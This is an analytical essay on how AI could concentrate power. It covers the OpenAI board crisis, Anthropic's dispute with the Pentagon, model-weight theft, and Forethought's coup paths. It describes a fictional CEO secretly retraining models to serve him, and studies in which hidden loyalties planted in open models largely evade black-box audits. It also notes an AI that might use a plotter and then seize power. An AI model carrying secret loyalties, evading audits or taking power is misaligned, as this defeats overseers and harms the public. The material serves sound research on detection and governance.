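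This episode is weak evidence that a laboratory's staff would restrain an ambitious leader, although it is sometimes taken as proof that they hold the real power. The staff restored such a leader and rejected the claim that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe. Many also owned shares that might have lost much of their value if the company collapsed. The dispute was about who should manage OpenAI, and there is no public evidence that either side tried to copy or shut down the models.

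The result also depended on OpenAI needing its 700 employees. If AI systems had been able to do most of the research, the board could have let the staff leave and kept the company running. A chief executive with such systems could also ignore a walkout.

### The emails about an "AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI's founders had argued about control six years earlier, in 2017, while negotiating over a for-profit company. They wanted the company because they expected to need far more money for computing than donors would give. On 20 September, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk and Altman, on behalf of himself and Brockman, that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want this, but Sutskever thought Musk's conduct in the negotiations suggested otherwise.

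Sutskever reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk worried that Demis Hassabis, who led the rival laboratory DeepMind, might create one, and Sutskever objected to a structure that would let Musk create one himself. He also questioned why Altman cared so much about the title of chief executive. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. He left the board in February 2018, and the emails became public in November 2024 through his lawsuit against the company.

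The exchange shows that some of the people building advanced AI took a contest for control seriously years before they had a system worth fighting over. They tried to settle it through formal authority, in the form of shares, board seats and job titles. It does not show that Musk or anyone else planned a dictatorship, because the founders were bargaining, and accusing a partner of wanting too much power helped the accuser. Musk did not get the control Sutskever feared, but in 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman and could not keep him out.

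### Suppliers and rivals

A company that owns data centres can cut off a customer's access within minutes, before any dispute over the contract is settled. This would stop a laboratory that had nowhere else to run its model. A chipmaker has less power over chips it has already sold, but it can refuse to supply the next generation. These threats are strongest while a laboratory is growing quickly and weakest if it has spare machines elsewhere.

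Rival laboratories can offer jobs to a company's employees, as Microsoft did, or models to its customers. A company that refuses a government's terms is in a weaker position if the government can buy a similar model elsewhere. Anthropic was in this position in early 2026.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In autumn 2025 the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove its limits on military use of the model and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI had made possible.

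These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which also explains how little practical control Anthropic had. The limits were only contract terms, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model. The government version had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Anthropic's practical influence came earlier, when it trained the model.

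On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's representatives that he had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from its contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later observed that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

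Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

Lin ruled on the first designation on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied the company a hearing and had exceeded its authority under the statute. The government conceded that Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic had no basis in that statute, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* (2026). Lin permanently barred the measures but left the department free to choose another supplier.

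On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the law in the California case is about sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the law behind the second designation covers manipulation by "any person". The majority accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even though the company had no access to the model once the military was using it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought that law also required malicious intent.

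Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December. For now, the department may exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, but the California ruling still bars the wider measures.

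Thayer (2026), who supports the department, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not a software company. But a promise to stay within the law offers little protection where the law has not caught up with the technology, as Anthropic claimed was the case for surveillance.

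The dispute shows that a government can seriously harm a laboratory without owning it, and that the laboratory can still refuse to comply. It does not show what would happen if only one laboratory had a superintelligence. Hegseth could drop Claude because other companies sold similar models. A government with no alternative would have a stronger reason to compel the company or take it over.

The courts were also slow for a race measured in months. Lin issued a preliminary order in March, but her final ruling came almost six months after the first sanctions. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The Clearinghouse also lists a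 brief in which employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic, a competitor of their employers, against the government.

The appeals ruling could also affect the owners of data centres. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud company would now count as a supply chain risk if it threatened to cut off a government that had not paid its bills.

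### How the US government could take over a project

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, lets the President require companies to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A person who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The Act also lets the government demand information, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them.

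A priority order could give the government first access to an existing model. It is less clear whether the Act could force a company to retrain that model or drop its conditions of use. Hegseth did not carry out his threat, so the dispute did not settle this question. The Act does not allow the President to take ownership of a laboratory. The original version let him requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

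In April 1952 President Truman, without such a power, ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons for Korea. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, by six votes to three, holding that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him the authority. That was fast for a court, but two months could be most of the lead that a laboratory has over its rivals.

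Other emergency powers apply to only parts of a project. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a President block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, so he could use it against foreign investors or customers. The Communications Act of 1934 lets him close or take control of communications facilities during a war or a threat of war, though lawyers could dispute whether an AI data centre is a communications facility.

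A new Act of Congress would be the firmest legal basis for nationalisation, and the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay just compensation. Congress has authorised similar measures before. Under a wartime law, the government ran the railways from December 1917 to March 1920, then returned them to their owners. After the Second World War, Congress went further with nuclear technology, restricting information about it and giving the government sole ownership of fissile material.

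A government may not need any of this if the company cooperates. It could become the main customer, make the research secret, put its officials on site or buy shares, as the US government did in August 2025 when it acquired about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. The company would remain private, but its managers might need official permission for anything important.

A laboratory's engineers could resign no matter who controlled it. A government that seized the laboratory would get its buildings, chips and weights, but might not be able to operate or improve the model without the people who built it. OpenAI's staff used this leverage against their board in 2023, when most of them threatened to resign. Engineers would lose it once the model could maintain itself and explain to its new owners how it works.

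### Who would command a national project?

*America's Superintelligence Project*, which Harris and Harris (2025) published through their company Gladstone AI, examines how the United States could run such a project. They leave open whether the government should nationalise laboratories or hire them as contractors. They say they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers, intelligence professionals and constitutional lawyers. They left many of the people they quote unnamed and blacked out parts of the published version, so outsiders cannot check much of the evidence.

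They conclude that nobody has experience designing oversight for a project like this, and that ordinary checks on power would fail. A political appointee with a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history, without having been chosen for such a role. Private laboratories have the same problem. One former OpenAI researcher told them that the board's function was "to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed. Another researcher expected that, as AI took over the research, Brockman alone might end up controlling OpenAI's most advanced work.

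Harris and Harris, who looked to nuclear weapons for a model, report that commanders below the President can launch them in some circumstances, subject to further checks, because waiting for his order might take too long. A superintelligence project could similarly let its staff make a few narrow, urgent decisions and send the rest to someone accountable to voters. Major decisions could require independent approval from several people.

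Harris and Harris acknowledge a limit to the comparison with missile launch controls. A launch officer has very few choices, roughly where to aim and whether to fire, while a person instructing a superintelligence can type anything. Two keys are enough to confirm that two people want a missile launched, but for an AI, someone also has to check the instruction itself and what it would lead the system to do. Harris and Harris suggest that if the system is very persuasive, no project member should be able to consult it alone.

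They also want overseers to talk directly to the researchers. People in both government and the laboratories told them that company policy teams filter what officials hear. Direct contact would be useful even without a national project, because an official who learns about a new capability from the chief executive depends on that executive's honesty.

Every additional overseer slows decisions and might leak secrets. Harris and Harris accept that security requires a small controlling group, while arguing that a small group is more easily corrupted. Requiring several members to agree would prevent any one of them from acting alone, but they might then turn on one another. Harris and Harris predict that existing checks would "simply fall apart", though in at least one recent case, Lin's ruling, a court restrained a government in a dispute over AI. But that case was about a contract, and the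 government had no superintelligence to help it get around the judge.

### Stealing the weights

A thief could bypass these disputes by copying the model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes. A connection carrying 10 gigabits a second could transfer it in about 27 minutes. If the laboratory limited outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, the transfer would take about six months. A limit this strict is impractical on machines that serve millions of customers, but it might be possible for a model that the laboratory keeps for internal research.

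The thief also needs enough chips to run the copy, so a government or large company would gain much more from a theft than a criminal with a few computers. The stolen model would not receive later improvements, so during an intelligence explosion it might be obsolete within weeks unless the thief could use it to start a comparable research effort.

Harris and Harris write that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. Insiders they interviewed for an earlier investigation said that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher said people at his laboratory joked that it was the leading Chinese AI laboratory, because China was probably spying on everything it did.

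In the public cases cited, Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer took AI trade secrets for Chinese companies, and hackers backed by the Chinese state stole a key that gave them access to sensitive Microsoft data. These cases make the theft of model weights plausible, but none is a confirmed theft of a leading model, and the stronger claim depends on anonymous testimony.

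Harris and Harris describe how a theft could decide the contest. China would watch an American laboratory approach superintelligence, steal what it needed to reproduce the work, quietly sabotage the laboratory and give the stolen technology to Chinese companies to finish. They point out that American agencies do not spy on American companies, so Beijing might know more about the newest systems than Washington does, including some of the officials nominally in charge of regulating the laboratory.

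Whether a superintelligence obeyed someone who stole it, or someone using stolen credentials, would depend on its alignment target. Someone who stole the system could try to retrain it, but nobody knows whether that would be as easy as it is with today's models.

Employees who already have access could copy the weights for a rival or train the model to secretly serve someone. A laboratory can reduce this danger by giving fewer people access, but then fewer people could notice or stop misuse by its leaders. Governments can also restrict where staff go, even at private companies. Harris and Harris cite reports that DeepSeek, a private company, made some employees hand in their passports, and that local officials told recruiters to stop approaching its staff.

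### Force, votes and strikes

Soldiers or police could occupy a data centre in an afternoon if its owners had no armed protection. They would control the building, but the owners might have deleted the weights or kept a copy elsewhere. Force works better against people, because an official who arrests the few engineers with access might obtain their passwords, or at least prevent anyone else from using them. A head of state who ordered either action would also need soldiers willing to carry it out, and they might refuse if a court had declared the order illegal.

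Legislators can set rules for all laboratories and can refuse to fund a government project. In the United States they can also impeach a President. But a majority has to agree, and legislators may not know what a secret system can do. A law passed before the system exists would be easier to enforce than one passed afterwards, when the system's controllers might use it to lobby against the law or find ways around it.

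The wider public has no access to the model and few legal rights over it. It has influence because companies need customers and workers, while governments need taxpayers, soldiers and, in democracies, votes. A general strike can stop a country today, but it would achieve much less if machines did most of the work. Harris and Harris imagine Xi Jinping with a superintelligence and an automated economy that supplied his tax revenue. He would no longer need the population's labour, so a strike would not threaten him.

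## How could one leader or faction seize control?

The people who carry out a leader's orders can refuse them, so anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs enough of these people to cooperate. The political scientist Naunihal Singh examined how plotters get this cooperation in *Seizing Power* (2014). He collected data on 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants.

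Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, a review of his book, he rejects the more familiar ideas that the stronger side wins, as in a battle, or that the more popular side wins, as in an election. Soldiers mainly want to avoid being on the losing side. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that people on the spot find it hard to tell whether a coup will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

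Suppose an officer gains 2 points by joining a successful coup and loses 10 by joining a failed one. An officer who stays out loses 4 points if the coup succeeds and nothing if it fails. If p is the chance of success, joining is worth 2p − 10(1 − p) and staying out is worth −4p, so the officer does better by joining whenever p is above 10/16, or about 63 per cent. In this example, the choice depends on p rather than on the officer's opinion of the plotters, and p depends largely on what the officer expects other officers to do.

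Plotters therefore try to make success look certain. Some have seized the main radio station and announced that almost the whole army supports them. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook, and the announcement can work even if it is a bluff. He also found that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often.

### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

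In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could seize power illegitimately by relying on AI in place of human supporters. They have in mind systems that are better than the top human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and that can control robots. They worry most about coups by heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

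Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. An army of obedient robots would not depend on such expectations. Robots have no careers to protect and do not wait to see which side is winning, so their commander knows in advance that they will follow orders. Human soldiers would still have to choose a side, but seeing robots already obey the plotters would make them think the coup was more likely to succeed. Plotters might not need to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

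An AI system has singular loyalty if it openly obeys one person or small group above the law and other authorities. Civil servants and soldiers may refuse an order to arrest judges, for example, but AI replacements with this loyalty would obey it. The new ruler could later replace even the human allies who helped with the coup.

Forethought does not expect AI systems to be this obedient by default, because the public would press armies and governments to use systems that follow the law. But leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedience, even if they aren't planning a coup when the systems are built. In one invented example, an army buys robots during an international crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. In another, a company builds AI engineers that refuse only illegal instructions, because managers say that further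 ethical limits would slow the work.

An AI system has a secret loyalty when it serves one person or group while appearing to serve others. Because the loyalty is hidden, people cannot object to it before an institution starts relying on the system. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper, argues that public scrutiny and market pressure might deal with a loyalty written into a model specification, but not with a hidden one.

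Forethought considers executives of AI projects the most likely source of secret loyalties. In 2025 it thought that the deception people could train into a model was still basic and easy to discover, and that an executive would have needed a lot of technical help. AI systems that do research could provide that help without any human engineer finding out. If the model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, Davidson writes that attacks of this kind could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research.

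Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most powerful AI capabilities. If every party, court and company had equally good AI advisers, each could use them to spot and counter a plot. Forethought expects access to narrow as costs rise, as the leading project pulls ahead or as governments merge projects. Inside a project, managers may restrict dangerous capabilities to a few people while AI replaces the researchers who now use the best models every day. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if the system were as efficient as the human brain.

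Some evidence suggests that access could widen instead. In a dataset the authors cite, four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than 20 have done so since. Followers can also copy leading models cheaply, and thieves may steal and spread the best ones. The authors think these reasons to expect wider access are weaker than the reasons to expect concentration, partly because Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that AI will make three years' worth of progress in the first four months after it takes over AI research.

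Each of the three risk factors makes the others easier to bring about. A chief executive with an openly obedient AI workforce could order it to build secretly loyal successors. A head of state with exclusive access to the best AI adviser could ask it how to persuade the army to accept obedient robots. A secretly loyal system could help its master fully and everyone else less well, so access would look equal when it was not.

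The paper combines all three factors in a story set in 2030. The US government puts all advanced AI work under a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. On the advice of an AI that nobody else can consult, he makes all later systems secretly loyal to himself, including the ones the army buys. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House. The story shows how the factors might fit together, but it isn't evidence that they would.

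### Which paths need a robot army?

Forethought describes four types of coup that use military AI and a broader group that uses conventional political means. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the arguments below the table.

| Path | Must the state already have automated forces? | Main risk factor | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed military command structure | Yes | Singular loyalty | Buyers who insist that machines obey the law first |
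| Hidden loyalties in military systems | Yes | Secret loyalty | Inspectors, and weapons from other suppliers |
| Hacking of military systems | Yes | Exclusive access | Good defences, and systems with different weaknesses |
| Privately built force | No | Exclusive access | Time, factories and materials |
| Gradual removal of democratic checks | No | Singular loyalty or exclusive access | Courts, voters, officials and journalists |

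In the first path, the armed forces deploy machines that obey one person even when the orders are illegal. The head of state is often the formal commander of the military, and so has a respectable reason to ask for machines that obey him or her. Today's military AI systems follow instructions and leave human operators responsible for making sure those instructions are legal. A system that could prevent a coup would have to judge the legality of some orders itself, and sometimes refuse one that a commander insisted was lawful. Generals may not want to buy such a system, even if developers can build it.

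Hidden loyalties in military machines would let someone outside the chain of command take control of them. Armed forces inspect the weapons they buy, but the loyalty may have originated several generations earlier, because a secretly loyal model may have built the AI that designed the weapons. If one company is far ahead in AI, it may be the only one with the expertise to inspect its own products.

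A hacker would have to disable or capture many systems at once. Forethought notes that armed forces are already vulnerable to cyberattack, but that their machines are too few and too dependent on people for a hack to amount to a coup. A more automated army would be a better target, especially if all its machines shared the same software.

The fourth path is the only military one that could work against an army of humans. Superhuman AI would design new weapons for the plotters, and automated factories would make them without human workers who might report the plot. A factory that makes civilian drones might switch to weapons quickly. This path faces the same physical limits as any other attempt to turn a short lead in AI into military power. But the plotters would need much less power than conquering the world would take, because they could aim to control one capital before the rest of the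 army reacted.

A government could also seize control gradually, without robots, by using AI to watch its opponents, censor them, spread propaganda and search the constitution for weak points. Forethought imagines a popular president who fills the executive branch with AI systems that put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the media protest, but judges, under pressure, allow it.

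If Singh is right about coordination, a gradual takeover would be hard to resist. Soldiers facing a conventional coup have to choose a side within hours, and everyone knows it. When a government removes one check at a time, each official may wait for others to object first. This path also depends least on inventions that don't exist yet.

### A chief executive takes power

The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, published in October 2025, is a scenario about secret loyalty. It borrows its dates and its fictional company, OpenBrain, from *AI 2027*, but says a similar story could unfold at other times and speeds.

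In July 2027, OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI copies that write software better than any human. Its chief executive expects the government to soon realise what superintelligence means and push him aside. He wants a good future for humanity but also likes being in control. He has private access to a model that refuses no requests, and the company's security is too weak to stop him. In August he has the model secretly retrain the company's systems to serve him while appearing to follow the official specification.

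The President then appoints a committee of officials and company representatives to oversee the project. The chief executive loses his special access and has to vote like everyone else, but the system the committee oversees already works for him. When other members think about taking more power, the system talks them out of it.

In early 2028, after lobbying by the committee and the AI, the government merges the country's computing power into one project. The heads of rival companies suspect OpenBrain's chief executive and get permission to test his AI with their own. The tests find nothing, and officials attribute the suspicion to envy. The armed forces hesitate to rely on the system but eventually ask it to design software for autonomous weapons, which gives the chief executive a hidden way to control them.

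He never uses those weapons for a coup. The AI improves his speeches and public image, an ally of his wins the 2028 presidential election, and he replaces the President's advisers with his own people. He ends up like a shogun, the military ruler who governed Japan while an emperor kept the throne. Congress and the President keep their titles, but foreign governments negotiate with him first.

The scenario requires that developers can give advanced AI the goals they intend, and that other people can't confidently check those goals, either because the tests are inadequate or because their institutions fail to carry them out. It also requires one company to have a commanding lead, which in the story is three to six months over its American rivals, and a chief executive who would take over if the opportunity arose.

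Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive would use AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent, assuming AI systems don't themselves take over. These numbers are personal judgements, since there is no record of companies with superintelligence from which to work out a frequency, and the highest is ten times the lowest. For someone who thinks an AI takeover is 40 per cent likely, they imply an overall chance of between 1.2 and 12 per cent. This doesn't include the additional chance of a takeover by a group of plotters.

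The authors think that a sufficiently concerned government could prevent such a takeover, and could do so considerably more easily than it could prevent misalignment. They also think a takeover is less likely if alignment proves so hard that governments have to organise a slowdown, because officials would then be watching the companies from inside.

### Hiding a goal in a model

The first two assumptions are in tension, as the AI Futures Project admits. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, its developers can hardly be sure that they gave it the right ones. But a plotter might be able to confirm a planted loyalty that inspectors would miss. The plotter knows whom the AI is meant to serve and when the loyalty should appear, and can test for exactly that, while inspectors have to search without knowing either.

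In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open model, to encourage users to commit harmful acts that would benefit one particular politician, but only in a narrow set of circumstances. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of new conversations that met the conditions, but in at most 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician and at most 2.5 per cent of conversations where the circumstances were wrong.

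They then audited the models without looking inside them, using five questioning techniques and 30 answers per technique for each model. Auditors who knew only that a hidden loyalty might exist found no sign of it, and telling them what triggered it did not help. When they knew the politician's name, the best technique revealed the loyalty in five of 30 answers (17 per cent) from one model, while others still revealed nothing.

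Five answers out of 30 might be enough to raise an alarm, because the researchers found no such answers from the untrained models when they checked the results by hand. But the researchers knew what they were looking for. In one variant, where harmful examples made up only about 3 per cent of the training data, even knowing the politician's name did not help the auditors.

Lamerton and Roger also used an automated auditor, which held longer conversations with the models. When given both the politician and the circumstances, it found loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its audits of the three main models. But the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of audits, so a suspicious answer was hard to interpret. Checking the training data worked better. A second AI model that read samples of it could pick out harmful examples even when they were rare, though it raised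 more false alarms.

Researchers have also studied hidden objectives more generally. In a 2025 study described by Lamerton and Roger, Samuel Marks and colleagues had some teams train models with hidden objectives and other teams search for them. Asking the models directly failed under realistic conditions, but tools that examined their internal activity could recover the objectives.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tried this on a larger scale, with 56 models built from Llama 3.3. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was trained not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied prompts,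 raised this to 58 per cent.

With the best tool, the agent succeeded about 87 per cent of the time on the easiest models, but the same tool helped very little on the hardest. Tools that examined the inside of a model did worse overall than the best questioning tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. Their averages include easily noticed behaviours such as flattery, and the agent knew that each model had something to hide, which a real auditor would not know. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger investigator might do better.

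*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) describes a more successful method. The researchers first screened 13 AuditBench models and kept the seven that showed their hidden behaviour in more than half of their answers to suitable prompts, and far more often than an unmodified model did. The method worked on all seven. This is encouraging, but seven models with strong, clear behaviours are an easier test than a superintelligence that is trying to stay hidden. An audit may also find nothing because the model has little hidden behaviour to detect, as the six models that failed the screening suggest.

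One deployed model has shown something that looked like an undisclosed loyalty. In July 2025, users discovered that Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI said that this was unintended and resulted from the model's information about its own origins. The case shows that a model can come to favour its owner without anyone announcing it, and that outsiders can sometimes notice, but it is not evidence of a plot.

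Lamerton and Roger's experiment shows that the scenario's first two assumptions can hold in a small model. They planted a loyalty with fair success, and auditors who lacked the right information could not find it. But the loyalty was narrow, and the researchers could confirm that it worked because they knew when it should appear. OpenBrain's chief executive needs a superintelligence that will serve him for years in situations nobody has foreseen. He can't confirm that with a few hundred test conversations, and a system with other goals might pass all his tests.

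*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) describes one way that planting a loyalty in a model could go wrong. When researchers trained models to write insecure computer code, the models began endorsing violence and the enslavement of humans in unrelated conversations. Similarly, a model trained to quietly favour one dictator might start praising dictators in general, which would expose the plotter. Banerjee doubts that this will stop plotters, because the loyalties planted so far have behaved as intended. However, those loyalties were narrow, so they are weak evidence about the kind a coup would need.

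Banerjee also suggests that a plotter would want a way to confirm that the loyalty had taken hold, and that defenders might discover the same method. Banerjee calls this a weak claim because it shows only that such a method might exist.

### What could go wrong for the plotters

A person who corrupts one company's AI has probably not corrupted all the others. Banerjee proposes that a suspicious government give the same work to models from several companies and look for discrepancies. Auditors could also test for loyalty to particular people. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority people and offices to test for, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with technical access. The Qwen experiment only partly supports testing for particular people, because knowing the name helped with some models but not others.

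Cross-checks work best while the companies are close in capability, as they were in 2026. In the OpenBrain story, the rivals are months behind during an intelligence explosion, and their tests find nothing. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead in this way. Rival models are also little use against singular loyalty. If a president openly demands obedient systems, there is no secret for the tests to find, so any check on the president has to be political.

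Another objection is that armed forces adopt new technology slowly and test it carefully. This would delay the three paths that need automated forces, perhaps until inspection methods had improved. Forethought expects militaries to become less cautious if a rival power automates first, or if AI researchers produce new weapons so quickly that waiting looks dangerous. The Pentagon gave this view some support when it pressed Anthropic to drop its limit on lethal autonomous warfare despite the company's warning about reliability. But wanting the legal freedom to use a system does not mean the Pentagon is close to replacing soldiers with it. Slow adoption also would not stop a privately built force or the gradual removal of democratic checks.

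Plots can also leak. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. If three people know, it is about 14 per cent. AI makes leaks less likely mainly by reducing the number of people who need to know. The AI Futures Project is unsure whether a lone plotter or a small group is more dangerous, because a group can reach more of the company's systems and may include the people who would otherwise have reported the plot.

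Even a lone plotter has to tell the AI what to do. Banerjee argues that defenders could therefore concentrate on the messages humans send to AI researchers, which are much easier to understand than a superhuman machine's work. This approach requires recording everyone's messages, including the chief executive's. OpenBrain kept no record of its chief executive's conversations with his private model.

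The plotter also has to trust the AI. The AI Futures Project notes that a chief executive taking power with a loyal AI would look almost identical, from outside, to an AI using a chief executive and later turning on him. The two might look identical to him too. The AI Futures Project hopes this will deter people, and it should deter some. For example, a chief executive who values absolute power at 100, betrayal by the AI at 0 and his present position at 90 should act only if he is more than 90 per cent sure that the AI is loyal, even if nothing else could go wrong.

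If he expects the government to take over his company next month, his present position may be worth only 40 to him, and he need only be a little more than 40 per cent sure. The deterrent is weakest for leaders who expect to lose power anyway, which is why OpenBrain's chief executive acts when he does. A government might increase the temptation if it announces a takeover of a laboratory long before it can supervise the people inside. A plotter who is wrong about the AI could still do great harm. Forethought thinks that a coup using a deceptively misaligned system might well succeed for a time, until the system took power for itself.

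## Why might those who share control turn on one another?

Dictators often have more to fear from their colleagues than from the public. Coups caused more than two-thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, as McMahon and Slantchev (2015) note in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, citing the political scientist Milan Svolik. Svolik distinguishes the problem of controlling the population from that of sharing power with the people who help the dictator govern. A superintelligence might largely solve the first problem. But if several people commanded it, whether they had seized it or received it lawfully, they would still have to share power.

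### Allies who can still rebel

Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* describes a dictator who can use his position to take power from his allies, while they try to deter him by threatening a coup. Svolik calls the dictatorship "contested" while that threat is credible and "established" once the dictator is too strong to remove.

Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, explain why the allies have to rely on such a crude threat. Business partners can ask a court to enforce their contract, but a dictator and his allies have nobody to appeal to, because anyone able to enforce their deal would also limit the power they want to keep for themselves.

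In their model, a ruler holds a share λ of the power in the country and needs a share κ to govern, so he recruits allies who hold the difference, κ − λ. Rebels who want to govern without him also need κ. People outside his coalition can supply only 1 − κ, so the remaining 2κ − 1 has to come from his own allies. The fraction of them who must defect is (2κ − 1)/(κ − λ).

Suppose that governing takes 60 per cent of all power, and that the ruler and his allies together hold exactly that much. Allies who rebel can join with the people outside the government, who hold the other 40 per cent, so the rebels need to bring 20 per cent themselves. If the ruler holds 10 per cent, his allies hold 50, and the rebellion needs 40 per cent of their power. If he holds 30 per cent, his allies hold only 30, and it needs two-thirds. If he holds more than 40 per cent, everyone else combined has too little power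 to form a government.

Each ally also weighs a challenger's offer against what the ruler pays and the punishment for a failed rebellion. If the payment and the punishment are each worth 1, an ally of the ruler with 10 per cent will rebel for an offer above 0.8, while an ally of the ruler with 30 per cent will rebel only for an offer above about 1.33.

Secrecy makes power-sharing deals less stable. A ruler who pays his allies less than he promised can blame a bad year, and allies who cannot see the accounts don't know whether he is lying. To deter him from lying, they have to consider rebelling whenever he reports a bad year, even if the report is true. Boix and Svolik argue that councils with regular meetings and open accounts remove much of this suspicion. Their example is Mexico, which had more than 50 presidents in its first four decades of independence. After politicians founded a ruling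 party in 1929, the presidency changed hands every six years without violence. Mexico's history fits the theory, but one country is not enough to isolate the party's effect.

Allies matter to a dictator because they bring soldiers, officials, money or the support of a region. A superintelligence could replace many of these for whoever commanded it, so one member of a ruling group might within months become too strong to remove. Open records would not protect the others then, because they could see him cheating but could not stop him.

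The same system could also be the enforcer that dictatorships lack. If it followed a written agreement among the members and refused orders that violated the agreement, they would not need to threaten rebellion to enforce it. This works only if no member can retrain or replace the system alone, so each would have reason to fear whichever colleague came closest to gaining that ability.

### Replaceable supporters

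*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, calls the supporters a ruler needs the winning coalition, W, and the larger group they come from the selectorate, S. A supporter who helps a challenger into office may later be replaced. If the challenger picks the new coalition at random, the supporter's chance of a lasting place is W/S. With 10 supporters drawn from 1,000 eligible people, that chance is 1 per cent, so the supporter has good reason to stay loyal to the current ruler even for modest rewards.

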